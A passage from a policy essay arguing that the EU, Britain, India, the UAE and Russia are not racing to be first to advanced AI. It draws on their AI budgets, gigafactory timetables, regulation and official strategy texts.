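Participating member states match these sums, which gives the €10 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at only about €1 billion, which reflects the first phase. That is roughly 0.5% of the EU's 2026 budget of about €193 billion, and the full €5 billion, spread over five years, would also be about 0.5% a year. By comparison, the EU spends about €55 billion a year on farm policy. An effort on Apollo's scale would cost the EU, with its economy of roughly €18 trillion, about €72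 billion a year, more than twice what the gigafactories are supposed to raise in total from all sources.

The timetable is also slow for a race. The Commission announced the idea in February 2025 and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction is due to start that year, and each site has up to 18 months from the signing of its contract to open. Some may not be running until late 2028 or 2029, more than three years after the announcement. A government that expected a decisive leap in 2027 or 2028 would have tried to go faster. The slow pace may also reflect how the EU works, though, since its 27 governments rarely agree quickly on spending.

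Size is another limit. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a smaller site must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, and later triple its capacity. If that factory is Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the site would eventually have about 72,000. The American company xAI already had around 200,000 chips at one site in 2025. The Commission and the participating states will also buy computing time for many different users. This is sensible for a continent of small AI companies but would not suit a single attempt to overtake the leaders.

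Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called this computing power a "strategic necessity" for Europe's technological sovereignty. Yet the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the hardware. The sites would protect European users if a foreign cloud company cut off their service, but not if the American government blocked chip sales.

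Europe also accepted limits on its own developers. Under the AI Act of 2024, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally assess and reduce its "systemic risks", and this applies to both the French company Mistral and OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a racing government to avoid such rules. Europe does care about speed, as the Commission has since proposed delaying other parts of the law to help business, but it adopted the rules for the most capable models when its own companies were already behind.

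### Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates

Britain has more frontier expertise than the rest of Europe, but little control over it. Google DeepMind is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014. In its National Security Strategy of June 2025, the British government put security at home first, then strength abroad, then the country's own industrial and technological capabilities, which is where AI mainly belongs. In that month's Strategic Defence Review, the government adopted a "NATO first" policy and treated AI as a way to make existing forces more effective. It promised a network linking sensors and weapons by 2027, and reserved at least 10% of the equipment budget for new technologies, not only AI.

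The British government set aside about £2 billion for its AI action plan, or £500 million a year if spread over four years. It spends more than a hundred times that a year on defence. Some of the AI money goes to a unit that backs British AI companies, and ministers have said they want the country to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". They want Britain to take part in the industry, which it could do without being first.

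Britain is unusual for its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 of them for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. It also checks whether models could copy themselves or escape human control. British officials can therefore learn what American laboratories have built, for a fairly small sum and without building it themselves, but the institute depends on developers giving access voluntarily. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the few companies that make the most powerful models, but the government's "Artificial intelligence update" of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

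Britain's delay in introducing the bill is better explained by the risk of losing investment, early access to models and Trump's goodwill than by a refusal to slow down in a race. Such a law would mostly affect American companies, and Britain doesn't have a lead that slowing them would put at risk.

India has never published a national security strategy, but its government's best-known goal is to make India a developed country by 2047, the centenary of independence. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the government promoted AI under the motto "welfare for all, happiness for all". The summit's working groups covered skills, inclusion, safety, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic and social development, and none was about reaching a level of capability before anyone else.

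The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. Part of this subsidises chips that researchers and start-ups can rent for less than a dollar an hour, and part supports models for Indian languages, which foreign companies have served poorly. India's defence budget is more than 300 times the mission's average annual budget. The gap is unsurprising for a country that borders two armed rivals, Pakistan and China, but it shows that India's leaders see that threat as more urgent than a leap in AI by a foreign laboratory.

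The United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes closest to putting AI first. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its strategy aims to make the country a world leader in the field by 2031. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. American companies will operate much of it. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those at home. It also funds AI laboratories directly through the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which has bought stakes in several of them.

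The UAE has also made a sacrifice for AI. The Emirati company G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei and sold its Chinese investments to satisfy Washington, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This carried some risk because China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners. The UAE had other good reasons to move closer to Washington, since it relies on American military protection and needs income after oil. Still, the decision is evidence that AI is a high priority for the UAE but being first is not, because it gave up G42's Chinese ties for access to American technology and is helping American companies stay ahead.

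### What these governments do instead of racing

All five governments want secure access to good models, because most of AI's economic benefits come from using it. Access costs much less than building a frontier model, and followers have usually been able to get similar capabilities within months. But a foreign government or company can withdraw that access. Russia learned this in 2022, when its foreign suppliers left.

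National models insure countries against losing access to foreign ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best foreign model is worth 100 units a year to a country, a national model is worth 60, and there is a 10% chance that the country loses access to the foreign one. With only the foreign model, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. With both, it is 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. The national model adds 6 units, so it is worth some money even though it is clearly worse, and making it the best in the world would add very little.

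If a sudden leap made the foreign model worth 1,000, the national model would still add only 6 units, and a country that lost access would drop to 60 while its rivals had 1,000. A national model is therefore reasonable insurance for a government that expects steady progress, but nearly useless for one that expects a leap. The modest national programmes in Russia, India and Europe suggest that their governments do not expect a leap soon, though they may simply be unable to afford better protection.

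Other countries make themselves useful to the countries leading in AI. The UAE sells sites and energy, which gives it some influence because expensive chips on its territory are hard to move. Putin wants to use Russia's strength in nuclear power in a similar way. He told the government and the state company Rosatom to consider including data centres in the nuclear plants they offer abroad. Sanctions limit how many advanced chips Russia could supply with the data centres.

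EU regulation and British testing are both attempts to limit the harm from other people's progress in AI. The EU can influence models it cannot build because foreign companies want its 450 million customers. Its rules have less effect on models that a laboratory keeps for itself. Britain can sometimes test models before release, which informs the government but gives it no power to stop anyone.

### Official texts that mention a leap

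The best counter-evidence would be texts in which these governments treat AGI as a security matter, and a few come close. Russia's national strategy of October 2019, as translated in CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), defined AGI, or "strong artificial intelligence", as a system able to solve varied problems, think and adapt like a person. It also listed strong AI among the aims of promising research methods and warned that achieving it could have negative social and technological consequences. In February 2024 Putin added a formal definition of strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The Russian government therefore took the idea seriously years before most others did.

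Russia's AI strategy also states that a few leading participants in the AI market were trying to secure dominance and "lasting competitive advantages" by raising barriers to others. This passage is about companies and market share, though it resembles a belief in the advantage of being first. In response, the strategy proposes that Russia join "the group of world leaders". It puts the population's well-being first among its goals, followed by national security and the rule of law, and then competitiveness. One of its binding principles is "reasonable thrift", which would be an unlikely principle for a crash programme.

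The EU has gone further in predicting a leap. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission justified the gigafactories partly by citing an expected leap in capabilities towards AGI. A month later its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Scientists later asked her to withdraw the statement, which the Commission had based on remarks by the heads of American AI companies.

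Von der Leyen predicted a leap in AI capability to argue for a more flexible EU budget. If she believed this, the Commission accepted the first part of the claim, that a leap is coming, but it did not act on the other three. The Commission then offered sites that may not open until late 2028 or 2029, at a cost of about 0.5% of annual spending.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the international text that most clearly treats frontier AI as a danger. Britain, India, the UAE, the EU, the United States and China all signed it and promised to cooperate on the risks. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including unintended harm, but fear of an accident gives a government only a weak reason to want to be first.

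### Whether only two governments count

A defender of the claim can answer that none of this matters, because only the United States and China could win. A government with no chance of winning would be foolish to spend 0.4% of its GDP on a race, however much it wanted to win. This is a good point about spending. The reader who starts with a 30% estimate that a certain government has the priority would learn little from seeing it stay out of the race if it is far behind. Such a government would probably stay out even if it had the priority, say with probability 0.8, against 0.95 if it did not. Seeing it stay out lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 27%.

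A government that believed in a decisive leap and knew it could not make one would have reason for great fear. It would try to stop the leaders, join one of them, or pool its money with others in the same position. Russia would have the most to fear, since a decisive American advantage would make its nuclear weapons useless. If it believed this, it would press for limits on frontier AI whenever it could, yet the declaration that Putin signed with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen doesn't mention AI. The UAE has joined a leader, though for other reasons as well. The behaviour of governments that cannot win is therefore some evidence of what they believe, but little evidence of what they would do with better chances.

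The EU's inability to be first in AI is also partly a choice. Its economy is about as large as China's, so it could afford to try. Its lack of large AI companies, cheap electricity and a single government is a real obstacle. But if being first were its members' top priority, they would at least have tried to change this, perhaps by giving up national control over energy and research money. They have been unwilling to give up such control even for defence, with a war on their border.

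Governments that can't win the AI race may still affect who does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. The Dutch government can delay China's chip industry through export licences and could in principle hurt American suppliers too.

A defender could still restrict the claim to the United States and China, arguing that each government puts being first above trade, territory and peace with the other. That would still matter enormously, since the two countries produce over 40% of the world's output and nearly all its frontier models. But the claim would no longer cover the more than 190 other governments, so only the conduct of Washington and Beijing could support it.
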